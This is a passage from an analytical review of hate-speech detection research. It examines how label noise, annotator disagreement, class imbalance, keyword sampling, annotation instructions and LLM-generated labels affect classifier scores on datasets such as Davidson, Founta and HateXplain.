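That is possible for a rare label, even though it sounds like a lot. In the earlier invented example with 20 hateful and 980 abusive posts, random mistakes left 39 abusive posts among the 58 with a hateful majority. A classifier that identified every post correctly would have a hateful F1 of only about 0.49 on those labels. Davidson's vote splits fit that example, but also others in which most of the hateful labels are right.

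A classifier can outscore a perfect one if the label errors follow a pattern. If the errors are random, the posts don't reveal which labels are wrong, and no classifier can expect to beat 0.73 in the first example. But annotators also have habits. Suppose the 12 hateful posts recorded as abusive are all sexist insults, and the 23 abusive posts recorded as hateful all contain a racial slur used between friends. A classifier trained on labels with the same habits can learn them and reach a hateful F1 of 1.00, while breaking the guideline on 35 posts.

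Real datasets contain such patterns. For example, Davidson's coders tended to treat sexist terms as only offensive. Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, counted slurs in the Davidson and Founta datasets and found that gender-related slurs were more common in the abusive class and ethnic slurs in the hateful class. A classifier can therefore improve its score by learning which groups annotators tend to treat as targets of hate, whatever the guideline requires.

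### Errors in the training labels

Random errors in the training labels do limited harm if there are plenty of examples. If annotators mislabel 20% of hateful posts at random, four out of five similar posts still have the right label, and a classifier trained on enough of them will label such posts hateful.

Hateful posts are scarce. In the first example above, 23 of the 71 posts recorded as hateful are really abusive. If the training labels had the same errors, about a third of the classifier's examples of hate would be wrong, compared with only about 2% of its examples of abuse. With so few examples of hate, a large model may memorise the wrong ones.

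If annotators instead make a consistent error, such as recording every sexist insult as abusive, more training data only reinforces the classifier's mistake. This doesn't lower its F1 if the test labels contain the same mistake, which they usually do because researchers normally split one labelled dataset into training and test parts. Testing the classifier on carefully corrected labels would reveal the problem.

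*An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) tested how the effect of noisy training labels changes as one class becomes rarer. It used two image tasks, one of which was telling cats from dogs. The researchers added artificial label errors and varied the class mix while keeping the total number of images fixed. The performance gap between models trained on clean and noisy labels widened as the classes became more unequal in size. The study used images rather than posts and measured average precision and the area under the precision-recall curve, not F1. Still, scarce examples would make noise more harmful for hateful posts too.

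For social media posts, the most useful comparison comes from *Agreeing to Disagree*, which varied annotator agreement separately in the training and test data. Five annotators labelled each tweet as offensive or not. The researchers then trained a BERT classifier on sets of 900 tweets, half of them offensive, with the same level of agreement within each set.

| Training tweets | F1 on tweets with a 5–0 vote | F1 on tweets with a 4–1 vote | F1 on tweets with a 3–2 vote |
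|---|---|---|---|
| 900 with a 5–0 vote | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 900 with a 3–2 vote | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

A classifier trained on unanimously labeled tweets scored an F1 of 0.85 on unanimous test tweets, while one trained on contested tweets scored 0.66. Annotator agreement on the test tweets mattered even more, since the first classifier scored only 0.55 on tweets with a 3–2 vote. Class imbalance can't explain either drop, because the two training classes were equal in size.

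The researchers also replaced the labels of the 3–2 training tweets with coin flips. Average F1 over all the test tweets fell from 0.64 to 0.51, compared with 0.75 for training on unanimous tweets. By this measure, training on contested labels scored a little over halfway between training on coin flips and training on unanimous labels. Training on all 2,700 tweets, including the contested ones, gave the same 0.75 as training on only the 900 unanimous ones.

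These figures concern labels that separate offensive from inoffensive tweets. Labels that separate hateful from abusive posts could be noisier, and the hateful class is usually much smaller, so contested training labels may do more harm to classifiers that make this distinction.

### Unanimous and majority labels in HateXplain

*More Than a Model* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a two-by-two design on *HateXplain* to try to measure the effect of ambiguity. It varied the labels, using either all posts with a majority label or only those on which all three annotators agreed. It also varied the task, using either the original three classes or just two, normal and "toxic", with the latter combining hateful and offensive posts.

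For each of the four combinations, they trained five classifiers on 60% of the posts, chose settings on 20% and tested on the remaining 20%. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, was the best classifier every time.

| Task | Weighted F1, unanimous posts | Weighted F1, majority labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or toxic | 0.813 (13,761 posts) | 0.745 (20,148 posts) | 0.068 |
| Normal, offensive or hateful | 0.817 (9,845 posts) | 0.689 (19,229 posts) | 0.127 |

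The other four classifiers lost between 0.11 and 0.14 on the three-class task, so the drop does not depend on one kind of model. It does not depend on the number of posts either, since ALBERT still scored about 0.69 when Xu and colleagues randomly cut the majority-label data to 9,845 posts.

They attribute the drop to label ambiguity and conclude that ambiguity limits classifiers more than model design does. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because it removed contested posts from the test set as well as the training set. Contested posts can be hard to classify even when their labels are right, so the filtering removed difficult posts along with doubtful labels, and the gain overstates the effect of label noise.

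An earlier result suggests that most of the gain came from the easier test. ALBERT, trained only on unanimous posts, labelled about 81% of the unanimous test posts correctly. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on majority labels, including those of contested posts, and it labelled 80.1% of unanimous posts correctly. Cleaner training labels seem to have added only about one percentage point. They may have added somewhat more, because ALBERT is a different model and had less than half as many training posts, which makes the comparison rough.

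The filter also changed the class mix. It removed 68% of the offensive posts, 50% of the hateful ones and 34% of the normal ones, and weighted F1 gives larger classes more weight. Suppose a classifier had an F1 of 0.75 on normal and hateful posts and 0.55 on offensive ones in both datasets. Its weighted F1 would rise from 0.69 to 0.71 only because offensive posts make up a smaller share of the unanimous data. That rise would be a small part of the 0.127, and it would not be due to better labels.

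Xu and colleagues also conclude that ambiguity does more harm when the task is more complex, because the drop was almost twice as large with three classes as with two. But the filter removed 49% of posts with three classes and only 32% with two. The difference is mostly due to boundary posts, where annotators were split only between hateful and offensive. There are 3,916 of these, calculated from the class sizes. They stay in the unanimous two-class data, because all three annotators count as agreeing that the post is toxic, but are removed from the three-class data. The unanimous three-class data therefore contain none of the posts that make three classes harder than two, which may be why ALBERT scored about the same on both unanimous tasks.

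The study reports only averages over the classes, so the loss for the hateful label alone could be larger or smaller than 0.127.

A cleaner experiment would isolate the effect of the training labels by training one classifier on posts with unanimous labels and another on an equal number with majority labels, then testing both on the same posts. To isolate the effect of the test labels, researchers would need new, more reliable labels for the same contested posts, so that only the labels changed.

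### Training without the abusive class

In the master's thesis *Modeling Offensive Language as a Distinct Class for Hate Speech Detection*, Kim (2025) changed the classes instead of the labels, training RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, five times on each of several combinations of the three classes in Davidson's data. The test set had 147 hateful, 1,912 offensive and 420 normal tweets.

| Training classes | Test tweets | Hateful precision | Hateful recall | Hateful F1 |
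|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, offensive, normal | All | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Hateful, everything else | All | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Hateful, normal | Hateful and normal only | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Hateful, normal | All | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.14 |

A separate offensive class made no difference to hate detection, although Kim had expected it to help. Merging offensive and normal tweets left hateful F1 at 0.44. Merging hateful and offensive tweets instead gave the combined class an F1 of 0.98. As with the merged classes in *EkoHate*, the classifier could detect objectionable tweets but not identify which were hateful.

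Removing the offensive tweets from both training and testing raised hateful F1 from 0.44 to 0.90. Some of that rise is due to the class mix, because hateful tweets went from 6% of the test set to 26%. To estimate how much, suppose normal tweets had replaced the removed ones, keeping hateful tweets at 6%. The classifier wrongly labeled 2.4% of normal tweets as hateful, so it would have produced about 57 false positives instead of ten, and hateful F1 would have been about 0.77. This estimate assumes that the error rates would stay the same, but it suggests that the rarity of hateful tweets in the test set accounts for less than a third of the rise.

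The high hateful F1 fell to 0.14 when the offensive tweets were added back, as the same classifier labeled 1,553 of the 1,912 offensive tweets hateful. It had learned to separate hateful tweets from harmless ones. Slurs and aggressive language were apparently enough for that, but they are of little use for separating hate from abuse.

Most of the difficulty in the experiment is in separating hateful posts from offensive ones, but this doesn't establish that those labels are ambiguous. A clear rule that depends on subtle features of a post could produce the same scores, because the classifier could still confuse the two classes even if every annotator applied the rule correctly.

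Kim also tested the three-class classifier on a relabelled version of HateCheck, a set of short sentences written to test particular skills, such as handling negation. HateCheck originally had only hateful and non-hateful labels. Three people, including Kim, sorted 254 doubtful sentences from HateCheck and a later extension into the three classes. The sentences already marked hateful kept their label.

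| | Davidson test set | Relabelled HateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful share of all posts | 6% | 66% |
| Hateful posts predicted hateful | 43% | 33% |
| Hateful posts predicted offensive | 49% | 22% |
| Hateful posts predicted normal | 8% | 45% |
| Hateful precision | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Hateful F1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The hateful F1 is the same on both sets, but the errors are different. On HateCheck, the classifier mostly mistook hateful sentences for normal ones. Hateful is the largest class there, and people wrote its sentences to be clear examples, so neither rarity nor ambiguity in the test labels can account for much of the low score. The classifier relied heavily on slurs and swear words. It often missed hateful sentences that lacked them, and it flagged harmless sentences that quoted hate speech to condemn it.

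The training labels may still explain part of the low hateful score, since the classifier learned from Davidson's data, where hateful tweets are rare and their labels are contested. Recall also varied a lot across the five runs, with a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.14.

Some evidence suggests that training with the offensive tweets did harm. A classifier trained only on hateful and normal tweets found more of the hate in most of HateCheck's hateful categories than one trained to separate normal tweets from a combined class of hateful and offensive ones. The median improvement across 16 categories was 23 percentage points, and the improvement for direct threats was 44. Kim suggests that the offensive tweets had so outnumbered the hateful ones that the classifier learned mainly about profanity, and that removing them also removed a noisy boundary between the two labels. The experiment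 changed both at once, so it can't show which mattered more.

### Rival explanations

The low hateful score may also come partly from having few hateful examples. Kim trained the classifiers on only about 1,140 hateful tweets from Davidson's data. That was enough to reach an F1 of 0.90 when separating hateful tweets from normal ones, but the finer distinction between hateful and abusive tweets may need more examples. Kim did not try balancing the classes during training.

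*HateXplain* has slightly more hateful posts than offensive ones, about 5,900 against 5,500, yet ALBERT's weighted F1 on its majority labels was only 0.69. A shortage of hateful posts therefore can't be the main problem in this dataset.

Keyword sampling, which searches for slurs and swear words, collects posts that look alike but differ in meaning. Yin and Zubiaga checked tweets against lists of 1,532 slurs and 298 other swear words.

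| Tweets containing a listed word | Davidson | Founta |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 98% | 54% |
| Abusive | 99.9% | 87% |
| Normal (for Founta, including spam) | 96% | 8% |

Nearly every tweet in Davidson's data has a listed word, because its creators collected tweets containing those words. The presence of a listed word therefore barely helps predict a tweet's class, and the classifier has to rely on how the author uses the word. In Founta's data, listed words distinguish abusive tweets from normal ones quite well, but not from hateful ones. When Yin and Zubiaga trained BERT on each dataset, it tended to label hateful tweets abusive if they had a listed word and normal if they didn't.

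This kind of search also makes the hateful class relatively smaller, because casual swearing is much more common than hate. In the formula for noisy test labels, it increases A, so the same error rate *b* puts more abusive posts into the recorded hateful class. Keyword sampling can thus lower hateful F1 even when the labels are perfect, and it increases the F1 loss that label errors cause.

Biased sampling also affects how well a classifier works on posts from another source. Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, studied a dataset of similarly structured tweets, all with a group as the subject of a negative verb, as in "Muslims bungle everything". Three simple classifiers reached a macro F1 of 0.71 to 0.74 on this dataset, but scored 15 to 21 points lower on more varied tweets.

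The researchers then added a fifth of the varied tweets to the training data and tested on the rest. Two of the classifiers recovered to 0.71, so the varied tweets were not inherently much harder. Both datasets had roughly equal classes, so rarity can't explain the earlier drop, but different people labelled them, and Parent and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions probably differed too. This effect can't explain the low hateful scores on Davidson's and Founta's data, because the training and test posts there came from the same search.

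**Hate without slurs.** Classifiers tend to label tweets with no listed word as normal, which could account for many of the misses in Founta's data, where 46% of hateful tweets have no such word. In Davidson's data only 22 of 1,430 hateful tweets have none, which fits Kim's finding that the classifier called only 8% of the hateful test tweets normal. Some of Davidson's tweets may still express hate indirectly, since a listed word can appear in a tweet without being the hateful part, but hateful tweets with no listed word are too rare in this dataset to explain an F1 of 0.44.

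Class size also matters. Yin and Zubiaga included a third dataset, AbuseEval, in which the more serious class covers intentional abuse of any kind and outnumbers the merely offensive tweets. Three-quarters of the tweets in that class contain no listed word, yet BERT recognised a much larger share of them than of the hateful tweets without listed words in the other two datasets. With enough examples, then, a classifier can learn to recognise at least some abuse that has no obvious keywords.

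Missing context could also explain the low hateful score, but this explanation overlaps with label ambiguity. *Agreeing to Disagree* found that many tweets with a 3–2 vote referred to something in an earlier tweet. In one, the writer regrets not having thrown "this clowns bike" off a bridge. Without the earlier tweet, the classifier has no more information than the annotators did.

Showing annotators the whole conversation might produce better labels, but it wouldn't necessarily raise F1. If the classifier still receives only the single post, it has to predict a label that depends on context missing from its input.

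## What happens when the same posts are labelled again?

Relabelling a dataset replaces its labels but keeps the difficult posts that would be lost by filtering out contested ones. Researchers have used it to test how the labels are affected by a definition, the way the question is asked, and who answers it.

Different people usually do the relabelling, and this alone changes some labels. *Consistency is Key* found that even the same people gave a different label about a quarter of the time when they saw contested tweets again. A changed label is therefore not necessarily due to changed instructions.

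### A definition or a full guideline

Showing annotators a short definition of hate speech does not seem to make them agree more. For *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), Ross, Rist and colleagues collected German tweets about the refugee crisis using hashtags that can serve as insults. The six researchers knew the published definitions, but when they labelled the tweets themselves, their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.38.

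They then gave 20 of the tweets to 56 internet users. Of these, 25 were randomly assigned to see Twitter's rule against hateful conduct at the start and above every tweet. The other 31 saw no definition.

| Average answer | Definition shown | No definition |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet is hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% |
| Twitter should ban the tweet | 32.6% | 17.6% |
| Offensiveness, from 1 to 6 | 3.49 | 3.42 |

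Alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 for every question in both groups, and it was not consistently higher in the group that saw the definition. The two groups' answers differed statistically significantly only on the question about banning. People who had seen the definition gave the same answer about hate speech and about banning 96% of the time. Ross and colleagues conclude that these people had partly adopted the definition as their own opinion. But the definition was Twitter's rule on what users may not post, so the two questions were almost the same for this group.

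The definition hardly changed which tweets people tended to call hate speech. The share of people who chose that label for each of the 20 tweets had a correlation of 0.90 between the two groups. This is compatible with the low alpha because individual differences largely cancel out in an average. If single annotators agree at about 0.2, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 25 × 0.2 / (1 + 24 × 0.2) = 0.86 for an average over 25 people and 0.89 for an average over 31. Two such averages should have a correlation of about 0.87.

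A detailed guideline had a much larger effect in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which three groups of 20 British crowdworkers labelled the same 200 tweets. One group labelled by personal opinion, one followed the guideline, and a control group answered the same question as the guideline group but received only a one-sentence definition.

| Instructions | Percentage agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
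|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply a detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |

By the usual distinction, which the one-sentence definition states, a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it. People who read this definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their own opinion, and disagreements in both cases tended to be about the same posts. Knowing the principle was evidently not enough to produce agreement, and the detailed guideline probably helped because it settled particular cases in advance.

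Röttger and colleagues picked only tweets from Davidson's data on which the original coders had split two to one, half of them with a hateful majority. A kappa of 0.78 on such tweets suggests that much of the original disagreement came from the instructions rather than the tweets themselves. This agreement does not show that the new labels are right in any wider sense, since a guideline can lead everyone to the same questionable answer.

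Röttger and colleagues don't report how many labels changed, but the number can be estimated from how well annotators agreed. Agreement of 93.7% and a kappa of 0.78 imply chance agreement of about 71%, which occurs if 17% or 83% of the new labels are hateful. Half of the original majority labels were hateful, so the majority label must have changed for at least roughly a third of the tweets. Annotators were divided on about three-quarters of the hateful tweets in Davidson's dataset, so a detailed guideline could change a large part of that class. Nobody trained a classifier on the new labels, so their effect on F1 is unknown.

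### Five definitions for posts from three sources

Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Harmful Language Datasets*, did test a classifier. They took posts from Davidson's dataset, from a set of Facebook posts labelled for aggression and from the Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They treated Davidson's hate speech and offensive labels as two separate sets, which made four in all. Crowdworkers then decided whether each post was harmful according to one of five definitions:

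- hate speech, in Davidson's wording
- abusive language, including hate speech and profanity
- offensive language, meaning profanity or a targeted offence
- toxic comments, which are likely to make people leave a discussion
- anything that is hateful, offensive, toxic or abusive

The researchers ran the task five times for each definition, with different posts each time. Agreement (alpha) was low and varied a lot between batches. It was steadiest for the toxic and catch-all definitions, but still below 0.5. Using a dataset's original definition did not make agreement steadier. Annotators labelled Davidson's hate speech set more consistently for toxicity than for hate speech.

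The posts differed between batches, and the annotators may have too, so the differences between definitions may partly reflect easier posts or more careful annotators. Each batch also had only 50 posts from each set, which is few for estimating alpha.

Korre and colleagues next trained BERT on posts that had not been relabelled, then compared its predictions for the relabelled posts with both their old and new labels. The table shows the results for a classifier trained and tested on Davidson's hate speech set. Half of the test tweets were originally labelled hateful, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50 on the original labels.

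| Labels used for testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.82 |
| New, hate speech definition | 0.64 |
| New, offensive definition | 0.64 |
| New, abusive definition | 0.63 |
| New, toxic definition | 0.75 |
| New, catch-all definition | 0.76 |

The hate speech row is the most informative because its definition had the same core wording as Davidson's, yet accuracy fell by 18 percentage points. A new definition can't explain that fall, so it must come from the new annotators, the accompanying instructions and examples, or chance. If the same change of annotators and procedure affected the other rows, their lower scores are weak evidence about the effect of definitions.

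Accuracy fell in 66 of 80 comparisons across all combinations of training set, test set and definition. The paper's table mistakenly marks two of these falls as gains. Of the 12 real gains, 11 were for the toxic and catch-all definitions. Korre and colleagues suggest that broad definitions are easier for both people and classifiers. The classifiers may also have learned to detect objectionable language in general, whatever their training labels were called. A classifier trained on Davidson's offensive labels matched only 63% of the original aggression labels on the Facebook posts, but 83% of the new toxic labels and 84% of the catch-all ones.

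### The way the question is put

Researchers can also keep the same definition and change only how annotators enter their answers. *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) did this for hate speech and offensive language. The slides *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) describe what appears to be the same experiment, in which 1,007 people labelled 20 tweets from Davidson's data.

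When both labels appeared on one screen, annotators marked 41.3% of tweets as hate speech. When each label had its own screen, they marked 46.6% if the hate speech question came first and 39.3% if it came second. Changing the question order moved the share by about seven points, but there were only 20 tweets, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference.

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, ran a larger version and trained classifiers on the results. They had 917 American crowdworkers relabel 3,000 tweets from Davidson's dataset. They randomly assigned each worker to one of five ways of answering, and each worker labelled up to 50 tweets. Three workers labelled each tweet under each way of answering.

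| How annotators answered | Marked hateful | Marked offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

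In both experiments, annotators marked more tweets as hateful when they answered the question about hatefulness first. Some of the differences are small. Kern and colleagues report a highly significant difference between 29.6% and 28.2% (t = 5.93), but a simple test that treats all the labels as independent gives a t of only about 2, so this difference may be less certain than the reported value suggests.

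The effect of the single screen is less consistent. It produced the lowest share of offensive labels in the 2023 experiment but the highest in 2022, at 40.0%, compared with 35.4% and 33.8% on separate screens. Kern and colleagues suggest that people may tick one box and move on, or that seeing both labels together makes them exaggerate the difference. The hate speech button always came first on the single screen, and they regret not having tested the reverse order.

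All five conditions allowed a tweet to be labelled both hateful and offensive, because Kern and colleagues thought Davidson's forced choice was too restrictive. The original votes on these 3,000 tweets, calculated from the sampling table, were 26% hateful and 42% offensive. When coders could choose both labels, the offensive share rose by at least ten percentage points, while the hateful share in the single-screen condition stayed almost the same. This would make sense if many of Davidson's coders had found a tweet both offensive and hateful and had chosen hateful. But the coders, the platform and the year were also different, and any of these could have affected the results.

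The instructions did not fully remove the forced choice either. They defined offensive language as language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech". An annotator who followed this definition literally would never have ticked both boxes, even though the instructions also stated that some tweets contain both.

### Did the question change the boundary?

Kern and colleagues compared the most common label for each tweet across the five conditions. Alpha between pairs of conditions was 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech and 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language. The hate speech labels were less stable, but the figures do not show how much of this came from the form of the question, because different people worked in each condition. No condition was repeated with a second group, which would have shown how much the labels change with new people alone.

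The sample also makes the labels look less stable than they would be in the full dataset. Kern and colleagues chose tweets to cover every pattern of earlier votes, so 64% were contested, compared with about a third of all tweets in Davidson's dataset. More than a quarter of the sample were boundary posts.

The classifiers also help separate the two causes. Kern and colleagues trained BERT on the labels from each condition, separately for hate speech and offensive language, and tested it on the labels from all five. The classifiers did not do best on labels from their own condition, as they should have if the form of the question had moved the boundary in a consistent way. The hate speech classifiers trained in different conditions also agreed with each other (alpha 0.75 to 0.84) more than the labels did. Much of the variation between the label sets was therefore probably unsystematic, and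 the classifiers averaged some of it out.

On the combined test labels, the hate speech classifiers reached a *balanced accuracy* of 0.68 to 0.70, and the offensive language classifiers 0.77 to 0.80. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful posts the classifier gets right and the share of other posts it gets right. It doesn't depend directly on how many test posts are hateful, so the class mix in the test data can't fully explain the gap. Hateful labels made up about 30% of the training data, compared with 6% of Davidson's full dataset. Hate speech was harder to predict even with less severe imbalance and no forced choice, at least in a sample full of disputed tweets.

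### One question or two

A more substantial change is to split the judgement into simpler questions. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) studied hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. In an early pilot, annotators answered a single question about the whole comment, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.175.

The researchers then asked whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes. Alpha was 0.49 when six people labelled 200 comments this way and 0.43 when three people labelled each of another 950.

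The two-question version probably helped, but the comparison was not controlled. The main study kept only six of eight recruits after a qualification test, so better annotators may account for part of the improvement.

Asking separate questions also shows where annotators disagree. They agreed more on whether a comment was about immigrants (alpha of 0.57 to 0.59) than on whether its portrayal was negative (0.43 to 0.49). But they did not have to choose between hateful and abusive labels, and the harder question in that choice may be whether an insult targets somebody's group.

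### Experts and crowdworkers

Evidence is mixed on whether experts give more consistent labels and so make classification easier. In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), Zeerak Waseem had experts, who were feminist activists, and crowdworkers label tweets. According to Lopez Long, O'Neil and Kübler's *On the Interaction between Annotation Quality and Classifier Performance* (2021), Waseem found that the crowdworkers were more likely to call a tweet hate speech and that classifiers did better with the experts' labels.

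Lopez Long and colleagues found the opposite for classifiers. They took two samples of comments on news sites and relabelled the 3,456 that crowdworkers had called abusive. One researcher worked on each sample, and all three discussed the doubtful cases. They considered only 46% of the comments abusive. Most of the rest (1,514 of 1,875) criticised an idea or a policy without insulting anyone. Others discussed abuse or contained friendly or casual swearing, as in a restaurant review saying that Portland "does kick a little ass".

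They then trained and tested a simple word-based classifier, a support vector machine, on each version of the labels.

| Sample | Labels | Abusive share | Abusive precision | Abusive recall | Abusive F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial topics | Crowd | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Controversial topics | Expert | 4.1% | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Boosted random sample | Crowd | 8.1% | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
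| Boosted random sample | Expert | 3.8% | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

F1 for the abusive class fell sharply with the expert labels, but the class also shrank by more than half. If the classifier's error rates had stayed the same, the smaller class in the test data would have lowered F1 only from 0.29 to about 0.27 in one sample and from 0.34 to about 0.30 in the other. The rest of the fall must come from higher error rates, and the loss of half the abusive training examples is an obvious possible cause.

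Lopez Long and colleagues also checked an earlier classifier, trained on the crowd labels, against the expert labels. In the two samples, it had flagged 22% and 27% of the comments that the experts confirmed as abusive, but 16% and 19% of those they rejected. The rejected comments were thus somewhat harder for that classifier to flag, which is evidence against the researchers' suspicion that the experts removed the easier cases from the abusive class. A classifier trained on the expert labels has a different problem, because it must distinguish an insult containing "idiot" from a comment complaining that somebody used the word.

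The experts reviewed only comments that the crowd had labelled abusive. They could remove false positives but could not add abuse that the crowd had missed, so the abusive class could only shrink. The labels also had no separate hateful class, so the experiment tests the boundary between abusive and acceptable comments.

Yin and Zubiaga argue that experts rely less than crowdworkers on slurs and swear words, and that experts can distinguish abusive from offensive language while crowdworkers confuse them. Their evidence comes mainly from comparing three datasets. Crowdworkers labelled two of them, Davidson's and Founta's. For the third, AbuseEval, experts reviewed posts that crowdworkers had called offensive and decided which were also abusive.

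Their figures only partly support the claim about slurs and swear words. They used a chi-square test to measure how closely a post's label is related to whether the post contains a listed word. The test statistic increases with the size of the dataset, but dividing it by the number of posts and taking the square root gives a measure from 0 to 1 (*Cramér's V*).

| Dataset | Final labels from | Link between listed words and labels | BERT macro F1 |
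|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Crowdworkers | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| AbuseEval | Crowdworkers, then experts | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Founta | Crowdworkers | 0.76 | 0.74 |

AbuseEval's value falls between those of the two crowd-labelled datasets, so expertise alone can't explain the pattern. Davidson's low value has a simpler explanation, since almost every tweet in that dataset contains a listed word. Macro F1 was lowest on the expert-labelled dataset, but the three datasets also differ in their posts, class sizes and definitions. The experts answered a different question from the earlier crowdworkers, so AbuseEval does not show how the two groups would label the same posts under the same rule.

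### Checking only a classifier's errors

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* describes a review of *HateXplain* in which two researchers judged the recorded label problematic for 335 of a classifier's 597 errors. When they excluded those posts, the classifier's macro F1 rose from 0.68 to 0.80 and its accuracy from 0.70 to 0.81.

Most of that increase is automatic. The classifier got 1,325 of the 1,922 posts right, or 69%. Leaving out any 335 of its errors, even ones with correct labels, would raise this to 1,325 / 1,587, or 83%. (The reported accuracy rose less, probably because it is an average over five training runs, which do not all make the same errors.) The higher F1 therefore does not confirm that the 335 labels were wrong.

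The review also left out the labels that matched the classifier's predictions. Some of these may be wrong too, especially where the classifier has learned the annotators' habits. If the researchers had found and corrected mistakes in one in ten of the 1,325 matching labels, accuracy on the remaining posts would be about 75% instead of 83%.

The researchers knew they were reviewing posts where the classifier disagreed with the recorded label, which may have made them more suspicious of the labels. They worked independently, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed. A better check would mix the classifier's errors with its correct predictions and hide the predictions and recorded labels from the reviewers.

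Hakimi and colleagues ran a more comparable check, in which an expert relabelled 120 of their TikTok comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the majority label on 88% of the comments, and on 96% of those where the crowdworkers had been unanimous. The comments were sampled from the whole test collection rather than from a classifier's errors, so the 12% disagreement better indicates how often an expert would dispute the crowd's labels. The figure comes from a different task, though, and can't be applied to *HateXplain*.

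### Language models as annotators

Hakimi and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether language models could replace crowdworkers. They used two models, OpenAI's since-superseded GPT-5.2 and the open-weight Qwen3.5, to label about 26,000 comments by answering the same two questions as the crowdworkers. They then trained four smaller BERT-like classifiers on labels from each source and tested them on the crowd's majority labels. The ranges below cover the four classifiers.

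| Training labels | Anti-immigrant F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from crowdworkers | 0.57–0.60 | 0.73–0.74 |
| The same 3,800 comments, from GPT-5.2 | 0.60–0.64 | 0.72–0.76 |
| The same 3,800 comments, from Qwen3.5 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.69–0.72 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | 0.56–0.66 | 0.72–0.77 |
| 24,774 from Qwen3.5 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.72–0.75 |

GPT-5.2's labels were about as useful as the crowdworkers', or slightly better, when both covered the same comments. When GPT-5.2's labels covered all the comments, they gave better results for three of the four classifiers. The 3,800 human labels cost $316 and the full GPT-5.2 set cost $28, so a researcher with a small budget could buy far more labels from the model.

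GPT-5.2's labels were at least as good for training as labels from one crowdworker each. This does not mean that GPT-5.2 understood hostility better than people do. Each human training label came from one crowdworker, whereas the test labels came from a majority of at least three, and one person's label is a noisy estimate of the majority label. Majority labels for the training comments might have done better, but would have cost at least three times as much.

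The form of the question also affected the language model's labels. GPT-5.2 marked 30.2% of the comments as anti-immigrant when it answered one overall question, but 21.8% when it answered the two separate ones. Crowdworkers also labelled 5,000 of the comments, and they agreed with 49% of the model's positive labels from the single question and 61% of those from the pair. With one question, the model tended to flag any comment that combined immigration with a negative tone, including criticism of policy. Training on the two-question labels raised macro F1 by 0.02 to 0.05 with 3,800 comments, and by less with the full set.

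Even with two questions, the language models labelled some kinds of comments differently from people. On comments about border control, GPT-5.2 chose the anti-immigrant label 49 percentage points more often than the crowdworkers did. Among comments that rejected immigrants in metaphorical language, Qwen3.5 labelled far more as hostile than people did, whereas GPT-5.2 matched the human rate.

Such systematic errors may be more harmful than the same number of random ones, because a classifier can learn them. Classifiers trained on the full set of GPT-5.2 labels made 11% to 30% of their errors with more than 90% confidence, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A moderation system that sends only low-confidence predictions to a person would therefore miss more of the errors made by a classifier trained on GPT-5.2 labels.

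The task had only two classes, and an insult aimed at a politician counted as "not anti-immigrant", just as a harmless remark did. The F1 scores therefore don't measure how well GPT-5.2 would separate hateful comments from abusive ones.

### Which scores the experiments report

None of these experiments relabelled the same posts as hateful, abusive or normal and reported hateful F1 for both the original and new labels. Kim reported a hateful F1 for the relabelled HateCheck, but the sentences already marked hateful kept their label. The other classifier experiments used different tasks, different scores or both.

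| Experiment | Labels that changed | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korre and colleagues | Test | Harmful or not | Accuracy |
| Kern and colleagues | Training and test | Hateful or not, offensive or not | Balanced accuracy, AUC |
| Lopez Long and colleagues | Training and test | Abusive or not | Per-class and macro F1 |
| *HateXplain* review | None, but the researchers left out test posts | Hateful, offensive or normal | Macro F1, accuracy |
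| Hakimi and colleagues | Training | Anti-immigrant or not | Per-class and macro F1 |

Experiments that changed only the training labels or only the test labels are easier to interpret. Korre and colleagues tested the same classifier against old and new labels, so the difference in accuracy came from the test labels. Hakimi and colleagues kept the test labels fixed, so the differences in F1 came from the training labels. Lopez Long and colleagues changed both, so their lower F1 could mean that the classifier got worse, that the test got harder, or both.

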